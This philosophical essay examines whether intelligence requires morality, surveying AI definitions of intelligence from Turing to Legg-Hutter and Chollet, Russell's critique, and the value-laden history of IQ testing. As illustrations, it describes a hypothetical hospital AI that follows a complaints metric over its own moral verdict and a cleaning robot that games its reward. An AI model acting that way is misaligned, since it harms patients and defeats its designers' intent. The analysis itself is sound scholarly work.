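# Do Intelligence and Creativity Require Morality? Definitions of Intelligence and Artificial Moral Reasoning

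## What could it mean to say that intelligence or creativity requires morality?

Philosophers have long disagreed about how thinking well relates to being good. On an old and widespread view, people act wrongly when passion overcomes reason, which suggests that a perfectly rational mind would also behave well. On the opposing view, intelligence is a tool that serves good and bad aims equally well. The dispute now has a practical side, because engineers build systems that plan, write and solve problems, and such a system might become very capable without understanding right and wrong, or while understanding them perfectly well and not caring. Some philosophers and scientists think this is impossible because intelligence or creativity requires morality. That claim can mean at least nine different things for intelligence alone, and an argument for one of them may not support the others.

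In ordinary use, intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, including unfamiliar ones. A narrower notion, instrumental intelligence, is skill at achieving goals, whatever those goals are. Creativity is the ability to come up with things that are new and worth having, such as proofs, poems or recipes. "Moral faculties" are what a being needs to take a full part in moral life, namely moral competence, moral motivation and moral agency.

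An example helps distinguish them. A hospital has more patients than its doctors can see, and a computer system decides which patients they treat first. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) already raises the similar prospect of an AI model deciding how to allocate organ transplants.

### Competence, motivation and agency

Moral competence is the ability to recognise the morally relevant features of a case and reach well-supported verdicts about it. Suppose a man with a sprained wrist has waited four hours at a hospital and is complaining loudly when a woman arrives with early signs of sepsis. A competent system recognises that the danger to her life outweighs the order of arrival and that the loudness of his complaints is irrelevant, so it puts her first.

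A system's reasons matter as well as its answer. A system might put the woman first only because, in the hospital's old records, patients from her postcode were usually seen immediately. It would be right about her tonight but could be wrong about other patients next week. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) makes a similar point with an analogy from arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and so would not count as mathematically competent.

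Competence also includes noticing which facts matter morally. A patient's file may hold dozens of details, only two of which matter, with nothing to mark them out. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), call the ability to pick out such facts moral sensitivity. They use "competence" more broadly than it is used above, to cover both understanding moral concepts and reasons and shaping one's behaviour to fit that understanding. It is useful to name the behavioural half separately, because much of the dispute is about whether a being could have the understanding without the behaviour.

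Moral motivation is being moved to act by one's moral verdicts. Suppose a nurse asks the hospital system who ought to go first, and it names the woman with sepsis and gives excellent reasons. The system also runs the queue, but it does so using a setting that minimises formal complaints, so it sends in the man with the sprained wrist ahead of her. It lacks moral motivation because its verdict has no effect on what it does.

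The human counterpart of this system is the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as someone apparently rational and strong-willed who seemingly makes moral judgements but remains utterly indifferent. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person really makes moral judgements. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated, to some degree, to do it. If they are right, a true amoralist is impossible, and the hospital system either never sincerely judged that the woman should go first or had some motivation to put her first that the complaints setting outweighed. Bromwich (2013) reports that opponents of internalism cite everyday examples of amoralism to show that a person can sincerely judge that she ought to do something and have no motivation to do it. So even the claim that competence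 can exist without motivation is contested, although most people find the case easy to imagine.

Good behaviour does not prove moral motivation either. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a prudent shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. His customers get honest service, but Kant concludes that he acted from self-interest and not from any principle of honesty, because his own advantage required it. A hospital system might likewise put sepsis patients first because an insurer pays the hospital for each survivor, and it would then reorder the queue if the payments changed.

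A moral agent is something that others can rightly hold responsible for what it does. Suppose the engineers repair the hospital system so that its moral verdicts do determine the order of the queue, even when complaints rise. One night it makes a bad mistake and a patient dies. An inquiry would question the people who built the system, the managers who bought it and the staff who supervised it. Few would think that the system owed the family an apology. Although it has imperfect competence and something that at least works like motivation, the blame would fall on the people responsible for it. When Snoswell and colleagues speak of what a language model ought to do, they mean that a failure could justify guilt or blame on the part of its user or developer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* reaches a similar conclusion from Kantian premises, and places AI systems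 with infants, pets and hurricanes among the things that have no moral duties and bear no moral responsibility.

A moral agent need not have all three faculties. A doctor who knows that the woman should go first, but sends her to the back of the queue out of indifference, lacks the motivation and is still a moral agent. People would blame the doctor partly for being indifferent.

### Three senses of "requires"

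The other ambiguous word is "requires". Philosophers have distinguished several of its senses in the debate about whether morality requires empathy. In *Against Empathy*, Prinz considers different kinds of precondition separately, beginning with whether moral approval is partly made up of empathetic feeling. In a reply, *In defense of empathy*, Passos-Ferreira lists five kinds of necessity that Prinz rejects: constitutional, epistemological, developmental, motivational and normative. Two of these senses matter most for intelligence and creativity, along with a looser one from everyday speech.

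X constitutively requires Y when having Y is part of what it is to have X. For example, knowing how the pieces move is part of being able to play chess. Because such a claim is about what X is, a single coherent case of X without Y refutes it, even if the case is imaginary.

Y is a developmental requirement for X when nobody can in practice acquire X without Y. Concert pianists need years of practice, for example, but practice is not part of what it means to play well, and somebody who woke up one morning with the skill would still be a pianist. *From ape empathy to human morality?* calls this relation "diachronic", meaning that it holds over time, and reassesses whether morality requires empathy in this way, which Prinz and others had denied. Imaginary cases carry little weight against a developmental claim, which depends on whether anybody has actually acquired X without Y.

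Whether a developmental claim is true also depends on the learner. Children learn language, reasoning and a sense of fairness over the same years and largely from the same people, and they may be unable to get far with one without the others. Machines learn by a different process, so applying a finding about children to machines requires a further argument. Likewise, a clever machine without moral competence would not count against the claim about children.

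In the loosest sense, "X requires Y" means only that X and Y tend to occur together. This is usually what people mean when they say "leadership requires confidence." Neither strictly requires the other, so the claim can hold despite exceptions, as long as there aren't too many.

The three senses differ in strength. If moral competence is part of what it is to be intelligent, then nobody becomes intelligent without it, and the two always occur together. Neither of these consequences implies that moral competence is part of intelligence. The table combines the three senses with the three faculties.

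| | Constitutive | Developmental | Merely usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral competence** | Nothing counts as intelligent unless it can tell right from wrong in particular cases | Nothing can become intelligent without learning to tell right from wrong | Intelligent beings are mostly good at telling right from wrong |
| **Moral motivation** | Nothing counts as intelligent unless its moral verdicts move it | Nothing can become intelligent without coming to care about right and wrong | Intelligent beings mostly act on their moral verdicts |
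| **Moral agency** | Nothing counts as intelligent unless others can rightly hold it responsible | Nothing can become intelligent without becoming answerable to others | Intelligent beings are mostly answerable for what they do |

Replacing "intelligent" with "creative" gives nine more claims. The claim at the top right is modest, and a survey of clever people could support or undermine it. The claim at the bottom left is very bold. It implies that crows, toddlers and all existing computer programs lack intelligence, unless its defender specifies a special kind of intelligence. The constitutive claim about motivation is bold in a different way, because it implies that the hospital system with the complaints setting is not only bad but falls short of intelligence, however well it diagnoses sepsis. A common error is to gather evidence for a claim on the right of the table (for example, that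 clever people tend to reason well about moral problems) and then infer one on the left (for example, that nothing could be both clever and amoral).

All these claims make morality a requirement for intelligence or creativity. The reverse claim, that morality requires intelligence, is much less controversial, because a system that cannot work out who is likely to die tonight cannot work out who should be helped first. Examples of stupidity leading to wrongdoing support the reverse claim, but they do not show that wrongdoing, or indifference to it, is a failure of intelligence.

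### Evaluative judgement and moral judgement

To call a proof elegant or a plan wasteful is to make an evaluative judgement, that is, to judge it good or bad in some respect. We could not think effectively without such judgements, because reasoning requires deciding which ideas deserve more time and which to drop. Most of them are not moral. As a rough test, Snoswell and colleagues say that morality is about what one ought to do, such that failing to do it could justify guilt or blame. A mathematician who publishes a clumsy proof has done second-rate work, but she need not feel guilty about it.

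Both kinds of judgement arise in the hospital. If the system reports that tonight's schedule leaves two operating theatres empty while surgeons wait, it has made an evaluative judgement about efficiency. It is a moral question whether a wealthy patient's minor operation should take one of those theatres ahead of a poor patient's urgent one. Some judgements are both, such as that staff are wasting blood during a shortage. Some words, such as "cruel" and "healthy", both describe and evaluate, and philosophers call these thick concepts. The boundary is therefore blurred in places, but moral judgements are still part of a larger class of evaluative judgements. The entry on moral motivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2006) treats being moved by moral judgements as one instance of something more general, since judging that something is good for us, or that we have a reason to do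 it, typically also has some motivating force.

Many arguments that intelligence or creativity requires morality start with evaluative judgement and finish with moral judgement. An intelligent being must choose among goals, the argument goes, so it must have values, so it must have some kind of morality. The word "values" covers both sorts of judgement, which makes the last step easy to miss. A more careful version appears in *Reconsidering RGV, AA 06:26n and the meaning of ‘Humanity’* (2013), a paper on a footnote in Kant's late book on religion, which reconstructs the argument from the work of the Kant scholar Allen Wood:

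1. The rational capacity to set and organise ends involves the capacity to make comparative judgements of value.
2. The capacity to make such judgements involves an awareness of standards of value.
3. Morality, if Kant is correct, is the foundation of all such standards.
4. Therefore any being that can set and organise ends can also recognise and respond to the incentives of morality.

The third line of this argument explicitly makes the step from value to morality. Without that line, the argument shows only that a being that sets its own goals has standards of some kind, as a safe-breaker does. Anyone who accepts the conclusion needs either Kant's premise or some other way to get from value to morality.

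### Two starting points: Hume and Kant

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argues that reason alone never moves anybody to act. Reason traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and he uses arithmetic only to work out what sum he needs. The impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reason directs it towards the means. Learning that one thing causes another cannot move us if we are indifferent to both. Reason is therefore "the slave of the passions", in Hume's phrase. A passion does not represent anything, so it cannot be false, and Hume allows only two ways of calling one unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or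 it may lead us to choose means that will not achieve the end. Somebody who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a scratched finger therefore makes no mistake of reasoning. Hume also counts benevolence and kindness to children among the instincts of human nature, and says that these passions are often so calm that we mistake them for reason. His view resembles the orthogonality thesis in AI research, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (a goal wanted for its own sake).

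Kant agrees that cleverness by itself can serve bad ends. *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* opens with the claim that only a good will is good without qualification, and adds that a villain's coolness makes him more dangerous. But Kant denies that reason is only for finding means to ends. If nature had meant reason merely to make us happy, he argues, it chose badly, because instinct would have done that more reliably. Reason's proper purpose must therefore be to produce a will that is good in itself. Such a will follows the Categorical Imperative, a principle that holds whatever one happens to want: act only on a maxim (the principle behind your action) that you could also will to become a universal law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, for Kant, all immoral actions are irrational. The law binds a rational will because that will gives the law to itself,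 and Kant calls this self-government autonomy. He did not claim that everything capable of reasoning must have autonomy. In the footnote that *Reconsidering RGV* discusses, he writes that it does not follow from a being's having reason that this reason can determine its choices unconditionally, "at least, not so far as we can see". The 2013 paper takes him to be allowing that there could be creatures whose reason only finds means to ends that their desires supply, and it calls them "mere Humean beings".

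## How did AI research come to define intelligence, and what do the definitions say about values?

Most AI researchers have defined intelligence as how well a system reaches a goal, and have left the choice of goal to somebody else, such as an examiner or a programmer. Hume could have accepted this kind of definition. A bad goal doesn't make a system less intelligent under any of the field's best-known definitions from 1950 to 2019, and under one of them, taken literally, a system that refuses a bad goal counts as less intelligent.

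### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) preferred not to define thinking. He thought that settling the meaning of "think" by common usage would amount to an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a game. First, a man and a woman answer an interrogator's typed questions from another room. The man tries to pass for the woman, and she tries to help the interrogator. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning.

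Turing's imitation game measures how well a machine passes for a person in conversation. Turing decides in advance that the machine's goal is to deceive. He expects a good player to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. In one sample exchange, the witness takes half a minute to add two five-digit numbers and gets the sum wrong by a hundred.

The imitation game tests moral performance to some extent, because Turing allows the interrogator to ask about almost any field of human endeavour. A machine that recommended leaving a woman with sepsis at the back of a hospital queue would probably give itself away. But the interrogator can judge only what the players say. Turing lets them brag about their heroism as much as they please, and the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration, so a player with no moral motivation could win by saying what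 a decent person would say. A machine would also do best to repeat the moral mistakes that people commonly make, just as it does with arithmetic.

Turing also lists things that people say no machine will ever do, such as "tell right from wrong", "do something really new", fall in love, and enjoy strawberries and cream. He replies that people usually offer no support for these claims and are generalising from the machines they have seen, which were ugly and good for only one job. He then answers several of the items separately, but not the one about right and wrong. The objectors typically grant that machines can do everything except one thing, which leaves it unclear whether they think that ability is part of thinking or something additional.

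### Problems, goals and performance measures

Turing admitted that a machine might think very differently from a person and so lose the imitation game. The founders of AI as a field wanted to work on something other than impersonation. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) requested a two-month, ten-man study to pursue the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They hoped to make machines use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only humans could then solve.

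The proposal does not discuss which problems are worth solving. All it says about standards of success is that a well-defined problem comes with a mechanical test of whether an answer is valid. It suggests, in a conjecture it admits is incomplete, that creative thinking is competent thinking with some added randomness, guided by intuition. Its main conjecture covers moral judgement only if moral judgement is a feature of intelligence. That is the question in dispute, and the proposal would not settle it even if all its claims were true.

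John McCarthy, one of the four proposers, later defined intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" presumably excludes physical strength, money and luck. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he adds that it makes no difference whether the thing with the ability is human, "a Martian, or a mechanism". Marvin Minsky, another of the proposers, defined intelligence in *The Society of Mind* (1985) as "the ability to solve hard problems". That definition includes hard problems with harmful aims, such as how to poison a reservoir without getting caught.

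One of McCarthy's examples shows how little such a definition requires. MYCIN, a 1974 program, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments, and within its limits it did better than medical students or practising doctors. It could represent bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, death or recovery. So it was good at reaching its goal but could not represent the only reason the goal matters, which is that people can die. McCarthy treats this as a lack of common sense rather than a moral failing, and his definition gives him no reason to do otherwise.

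Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which taught a generation of students the subject, organises the whole field around the rational agent, a system that uses its initial knowledge and everything it has perceived to choose the action it can expect to score best on a performance measure. The designer writes the performance measure, and Russell and Norvig warn that designers can get it badly wrong. If a cleaning robot's score is the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift, a rational robot may pick up the dirt, dump it on the floor and pick it up again. The mistake is the designer's, for not rewarding a clean floor instead. Under this definition, someone outside the agent judges whether its goal is a good one, and that judgment has no bearing on how rational the agent is.

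### Legg and Hutter's formula

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers seventy-odd definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Ten of the eighteen from AI researchers mention goals or ends, and none of the ten sets any moral condition on what those may be. The closest to an exception among the eighteen is H. Nakashima's, which defines intelligence as processing information properly and adds that the system acquires its criteria for what is proper as it operates. Those criteria need not be moral, since a person learning to steal also acquires standards for doing it properly.

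The psychologists disagree more. Cyril Burt calls intelligence a quality that is "intellectual and not emotional or moral", and says that testers try to rule out the effects of a child's zeal, interest and industry when measuring it. Howard Gardner, by contrast, says an intelligence must solve problems or create products that have value in at least one culture, and the psychologist Stoddard lists social value among seven marks of intelligent activity. These conditions bring in values, but not moral ones, since a culture can value conquest.

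Legg and Hutter looked for what the definitions had in common and summarized it in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To express this mathematically in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they had to decide how an agent learns its goal. Its makers could build the goal in, but then each agent would have only one. They could explain the goal in words, but that doesn't work well even with a dog. Legg and Hutter settled on a reward signal, a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns it. They compare this to training an animal with treats.

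In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change its guess. The player is the agent, the coins and the payout rules are the environment, and the money is the reward. In this framework, "good" means only that something earns a high reward.

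An agent's universal intelligence is then its expected reward across all environments, with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in E

- Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) stands for universal intelligence, so Υ(π) is the score of the agent π.
- π is the agent. Mathematically it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. A program can supply the rule, and so can a person pressing buttons.
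- μ is an environment, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the same history.
- E is the set of all environments that have computable probabilities and never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect to collect in the environment μ. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a standard computer that Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
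- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. One that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and every further bit halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the results.

Legg and Hutter used weights because E is infinite, so they could not count every environment equally. They favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an examiner asks for the next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. A more complicated formula fits the first four numbers just as well and gives 58, but the examiner would mark that answer wrong.

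Nobody can write a program that works out K in every case. The obvious method is to run all programs in order of length and stop at the first one that produces the right description. But some programs run forever, and Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can identify which, so we can't always tell whether a short program that is still running will ever print the answer. A proof by contradiction shows that no other method would work either. Suppose somebody had a program that computed K. We could put it inside a second program that goes through strings of 0s and 1s until it finds one whose complexity is over a trillion bits, and then prints that string. The second program would be far shorter than a trillion bits, but it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

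So the formula defines intelligence but cannot be used directly as a test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as only asymptotically computable, meaning that estimates can approach the true value but no finite calculation is sure to reach it.

### What the formula does with a scruple

A toy example has three environments instead of infinitely many. The first rewards sorting parcels, the second rewards playing draughts, and the third rewards only harming a bystander. Two agents are equally able, but one refuses to harm anybody.

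| Environment | Weight | Reward of the compliant agent | Reward of the refusing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting parcels | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Playing draughts | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Harming a bystander | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.9** | **0.675** |

The refusing agent loses a quarter of its score, so on this measure its moral restraint counts as a lack of ability. An agent that wanted to hurt the bystander but was too clumsy to do it would also score 0.675, so the score can't be used to tell the two apart.

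Any agent that is indifferent to the supplied reward loses points in the same way, so the kind agent's loss doesn't show that the measure is biased against morality. An agent that sits still throughout the match because it finds draughts boring also scores 0.675, as does a malicious agent that ignores the board to torment its opponent. If the third environment rewarded rescuing the bystander, the kind agent would lose no points.

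The toy case also exaggerates how much a scruple lowers an agent's score. Only an environment with a two-bit program gets a weight of 1/4, and no two-bit program describes a world with a bystander. Realistic worlds need long programs, so they get tiny weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that performance in environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determines an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Neither a scruple about people nor excellent moral reasoning about them would therefore have much effect on the score.

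Burt would presumably have considered the refusing agent's low score a measurement error. A child who does badly because the task bores her is not less intelligent for it, and a good tester tries to correct for her boredom. Legg and Hutter cannot make this correction, because they define an agent entirely by what it does. A defender could reply that an agent's intelligence is how much reward it would earn if it wanted the reward. That is probably closer to what people usually mean by intelligence, but it requires separating an agent's abilities from its motives, and the formula has no term for motives.

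Some critics complained that the definition leaves out consciousness, creativity, emotion and love. Legg and Hutter answered that these matter for their purpose only if they measurably affect performance, and that creativity probably has a large effect. The same answer would apply to moral faculties. Among people who punish cheats, an agent would score higher if it could tell what they regard as cheating. But an agent that valued honesty for its own sake would score no higher than one that was honest out of self-interest, like Kant's shopkeeper, and would score lower whenever cheating was safe. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical construction of Hutter's that always takes the action with the greatest expected reward, and so would act morally only when that maximized its expected reward.

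Legg and Hutter concede that their treatment of goals is a simplification. In people, the nearest equivalent to a reward is internal, such as the pain of touching something hot, rather than supplied by the universe. A more accurate model, they say, would include a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. They refuse to give the agent complete control over its rewards, because it could then give itself the maximum forever, perhaps as people do when they take drugs. Allen Wood's Kantian argument begins with beings that set their own ends, which these agents don't do, so it doesn't apply to them.

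### Why leave human values out?

Legg and Hutter wanted to compare people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots on one scale, which tests designed for people can't do. Remembering strings of digits was once considered a hallmark of intelligence, but any computer can do it. IQ originally compared children with other children, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. That method gives no way to score a machine. Animals are also hard to test. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by their other senses, so an experimenter who relies on sight may underrate them. If success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria could rank as the most intelligent life on earth. Legg and Hutter also worried that whoever chooses and weights the problems in a test builds their own culture and values into the result.

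Measurement was another motive. Legg and Veness argue that without a more precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build generally intelligent machines will have no reliable way to tell whether they are making progress. Adding a moral condition to the definition would make progress harder to measure, because two researchers who disagreed about eating meat might disagree about which of two farm robots was more intelligent, even if they agreed about everything the robots could do.

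Including morality in the definition of intelligence would also make it harder to warn people about capable agents with bad goals. Kant's cool-headed villain is dangerous because he is clever, and we want to be able to say so. If only things with good goals counted as intelligent, then by definition no intelligent machine could have bad ones. A very capable machine with bad goals would still be dangerous, and we would need another word for its ability.

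It is less clear how far Legg and Hutter succeeded. Their weights depend on the choice of reference machine, and they admit that a different choice can change which of two agents scores higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal is an evaluative judgement because it treats preferring simple hypotheses as part of reasoning well. Legg and Hutter's definition therefore relies on evaluative judgements, though not moral ones, and some philosophers argue that any definition of intelligence must.

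### Chollet and the ability to learn

The definitions in this line since Dartmouth all treat intelligence as how well a system performs. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, objects to this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that with unlimited practice or built-in knowledge, developers can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but has almost no ability to cope with a new one. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, said they would count an agent as intelligent even if it worked by consulting an impossibly large table of ready-made answers, provided that it succeeded in enough environments.

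Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system already knew (its "priors"), how much experience it needed, and how much the tasks differ from those it has met before. Suppose two apprentices with the same background learn to open an unfamiliar kind of lock, one in three attempts and the other in three hundred. The first is more intelligent by this definition, even though they end up equally skilled. This holds whether they are training as locksmiths or as burglars, because the definition doesn't consider what a skill is used for.

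Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet thinks that we can't measure intelligence without choosing a range of tasks, and that general AI should be compared with people. His ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles meant to be easy for humans and hard to solve by memorisation or brute force. But comparing AI with people doesn't make morality part of the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the definition doesn't depend on whether a system sets its own goals, and warns that the benchmark may measure skill at one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. If moral problems were added to the range of tasks, a system would get credit for learning to recognise new forms of cruelty from a few examples. But this would measure moral competence as a skill, so a system that learned just as quickly without caring about cruelty would get the same credit.

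### Russell's criticism

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell rejected the model that his textbook had done much to spread. People are intelligent, he says, to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives, and AI researchers applied this idea to machines. But machines have no objectives of their own, so they need people to supply some, and people are bad at stating what they want. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too.

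The hospital system that minimises formal complaints has the same defect, because its managers wanted patients to be treated well but gave it a different objective. Russell argues that greater intelligence makes such errors worse, because a more capable system is better at finding ways to achieve a badly chosen objective that nobody thought to rule out. A field that measures its success by how well machines pursue fixed objectives may therefore do more harm as it advances.

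He proposes building machines that we can expect to achieve *our* objectives instead. Such a machine would start out uncertain about those objectives and learn about them from what people do. A hospital system built this way would treat complaints as evidence of what patients want, and it might ask a nurse before sending a woman with sepsis to the back of the queue. It would also have a reason to let people switch it off, since if they reach for the switch, it is probably about to do something they don't want. The fourth edition of the textbook (2020) includes the criticism and calls the older approach "the standard model".

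Russell calls the new machines "beneficial" and doesn't claim that they would be more intelligent than the old ones. His warning assumes that a machine could be extremely intelligent while pursuing a disastrous objective, so he isn't arguing that real intelligence requires good values. Serving people's preferences also differs from doing right, because people can want cruel things, a difficulty that Russell discusses under the heading of sadism and envy. His machine may repeatedly revise its estimate of what people want, but it doesn't evaluate whether giving it to them would be right.

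## Is calling something intelligent already a value judgement?

Calling somebody intelligent is usually a compliment, and several philosophers argue that the compliment is part of the word's meaning. On their view, "intelligent" is a thick concept, because people use it both to describe what somebody can do and to express approval. If they are right, no definition of intelligence can be purely descriptive, even one that doesn't mention morality. The argument is strong, but people can easily mistake it for an argument that intelligent things must themselves have values.

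### Choosing and weighing abilities

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applied this idea to IQ research in *Situated Knowledge and the Interplay of Value Judgments and Evidence* (2002), arguing that social and political values do and should influence science. In *Making Intelligence* (2022), Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li restate her argument and extend it to the benchmarks that researchers use to compare AI systems. They discuss intelligence as something that comes in degrees, as when we call one child brighter than another.

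Anyone who wants to measure intelligence in this sense must first decide which abilities it includes. People can repeat strings of digits, rotate shapes in their heads, calm a frightened horse and tell when a friend is lying. Experts and cultures disagree about which of these count. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that the disagreement persists because the facts about the abilities don't settle it. Testers include an ability partly because they think it is worth having.

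They must also decide how much each ability counts. Suppose one hospital system scores 90 for diagnosis and 60 for explaining things to patients, while another scores 75 and 80. If the two abilities count equally, the second system scores higher overall, by 77.5 to 75. If diagnosis counts twice as much, the first scores higher, by 80 to about 77. Further testing would not show which weights are correct, because that depends on what the hospital wants.

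AI researchers make the same choices when they design benchmarks. SuperGLUE, a benchmark for language understanding, averages the scores on eight tasks, which amounts to judging all eight equally important. A later benchmark, HELM, tests whether systems can detect abusive language, and its designers said they had chosen tasks for their social importance. Such choices also influence what engineers build. Image-recognition programs rely much more on texture and much less on shape than people do, and engineers have little reason to change this while the popular benchmarks don't penalise it.

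Some psychologists hope to avoid the problem with statistics. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman found a way to estimate a hidden factor, called *g*, that expresses what the results have in common. The psychologists Warne and Burningham propose that researchers study *g* because statistical observation determines its boundaries. This leaves less room for researchers' values but doesn't remove them, because somebody still has to choose the tests, and psychologists have long worried that a different set might produce a different *g*. Many researchers also want to study narrower abilities, such as working memory, but disagree about how many there are.

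Some researchers question *g* itself. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, point out that the statistical method shows only that a single common cause could explain the pattern of scores, and other causes could explain it too. Edwin Boring complained in 1923 that intelligence had come to mean whatever the tests test. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, similarly argues that throughout the twentieth century psychologists defined, measured and explained intelligence circularly, refining each activity by reference to the others.

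### Who did the ranking, and who came last

In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) argues that people have used the concept of intelligence mostly to justify power. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature because they lack reason, and that men have more of it than women. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans valued piety more than cleverness, and rulers claimed their thrones by divine or inherited right. Aristotle's argument became attractive again from the seventeenth century, when European states needed a justification for seizing other people's land. Scientists later tried to prove the supposed ranking of races by measuring skulls, and gave up when the evidence went against them. Francis Galton then set out to measure mental ability directly. He thought the poor were poor because they were intellectually inferior, and that society should discourage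 them from having children, a programme he called eugenics.

Alfred Binet developed the first test resembling a modern IQ test in France in 1905 to identify children who needed special education, not to rank everyone else. The American psychologist Lewis Terman, a eugenicist, published an expanded version in 1916 and predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". During the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million recruits to the US Army. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the results in a 1923 book to rank "Nordic" people highest and Black Americans lowest, with southern Europeans closer to the bottom than the top. The book contributed to stricter immigration laws, which kept out many Jews from central and eastern Europe just as Nazism was taking hold. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences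 was baseless.

People have made similar claims since. *Can Research on the Genetics of Intelligence Be ‘Socially Neutral’?* (2015) describes how Arthur Jensen argued in the 1970s that Black students were innately inferior and that this limited what federal education programmes could achieve, and how *The Bell Curve* (1994) attributed inequalities of race and class to inherited differences in intelligence.

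Critics who call intelligence tests racist often object to how testing can hold Black pupils back, as well as to its history. If teachers expect little of Black pupils, they may become discouraged and learn less. If schools then use test scores to decide who gets the better teaching, the low scorers fall further behind, and their later results seem to confirm the test. Critics who call the tests ableist object that a standard test, taken alone and under fixed conditions, ignores how a disabled person manages in a wider social setting.

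This history supports the thick-concept argument less directly than it may appear. Binet chose tasks that mattered for schooling, so his values helped determine what the test measured. Brigham's conclusion about inherited differences, however, was a factual claim, and it was false. His politics may explain why he found it attractive, but even a fair-minded psychologist would have had to choose the tasks and how to weight them. Cave says that the abuses do not discredit psychometrics as a whole, and he takes no position on the science of general intelligence.

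Cofnas (2016) makes the opposite complaint in *Science Is Not Always "Self-Correcting"*, arguing that people often reject theories about group differences in intelligence on moral grounds, without considering the evidence. In a later paper, *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, Anderson proposed a test that covers both complaints. She allows values to guide research, but objects when they drive it to a predetermined conclusion. Both a eugenicist who will accept only one result and an opponent who refuses to look at the data fail this test.

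### The psychometricians' reply

Psychometricians, the psychologists who design and study mental tests, can reply that choosing a measure for a purpose doesn't stop it from measuring something. A doctor takes a patient's blood pressure because she wants him to live, but that doesn't make the reading less accurate. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li report that Jensen held IQ tests to be valid if they improve predictions of how well people will perform in some larger and more important sphere. The tests do quite well by this standard, since scores predict health, length of life, school results and jobs. Psychometricians also don't have to claim that the tests measure everything worth having. Ian Deary, whom Cave quotes, says that intelligence tests don't measure creativity, wisdom or altruism.

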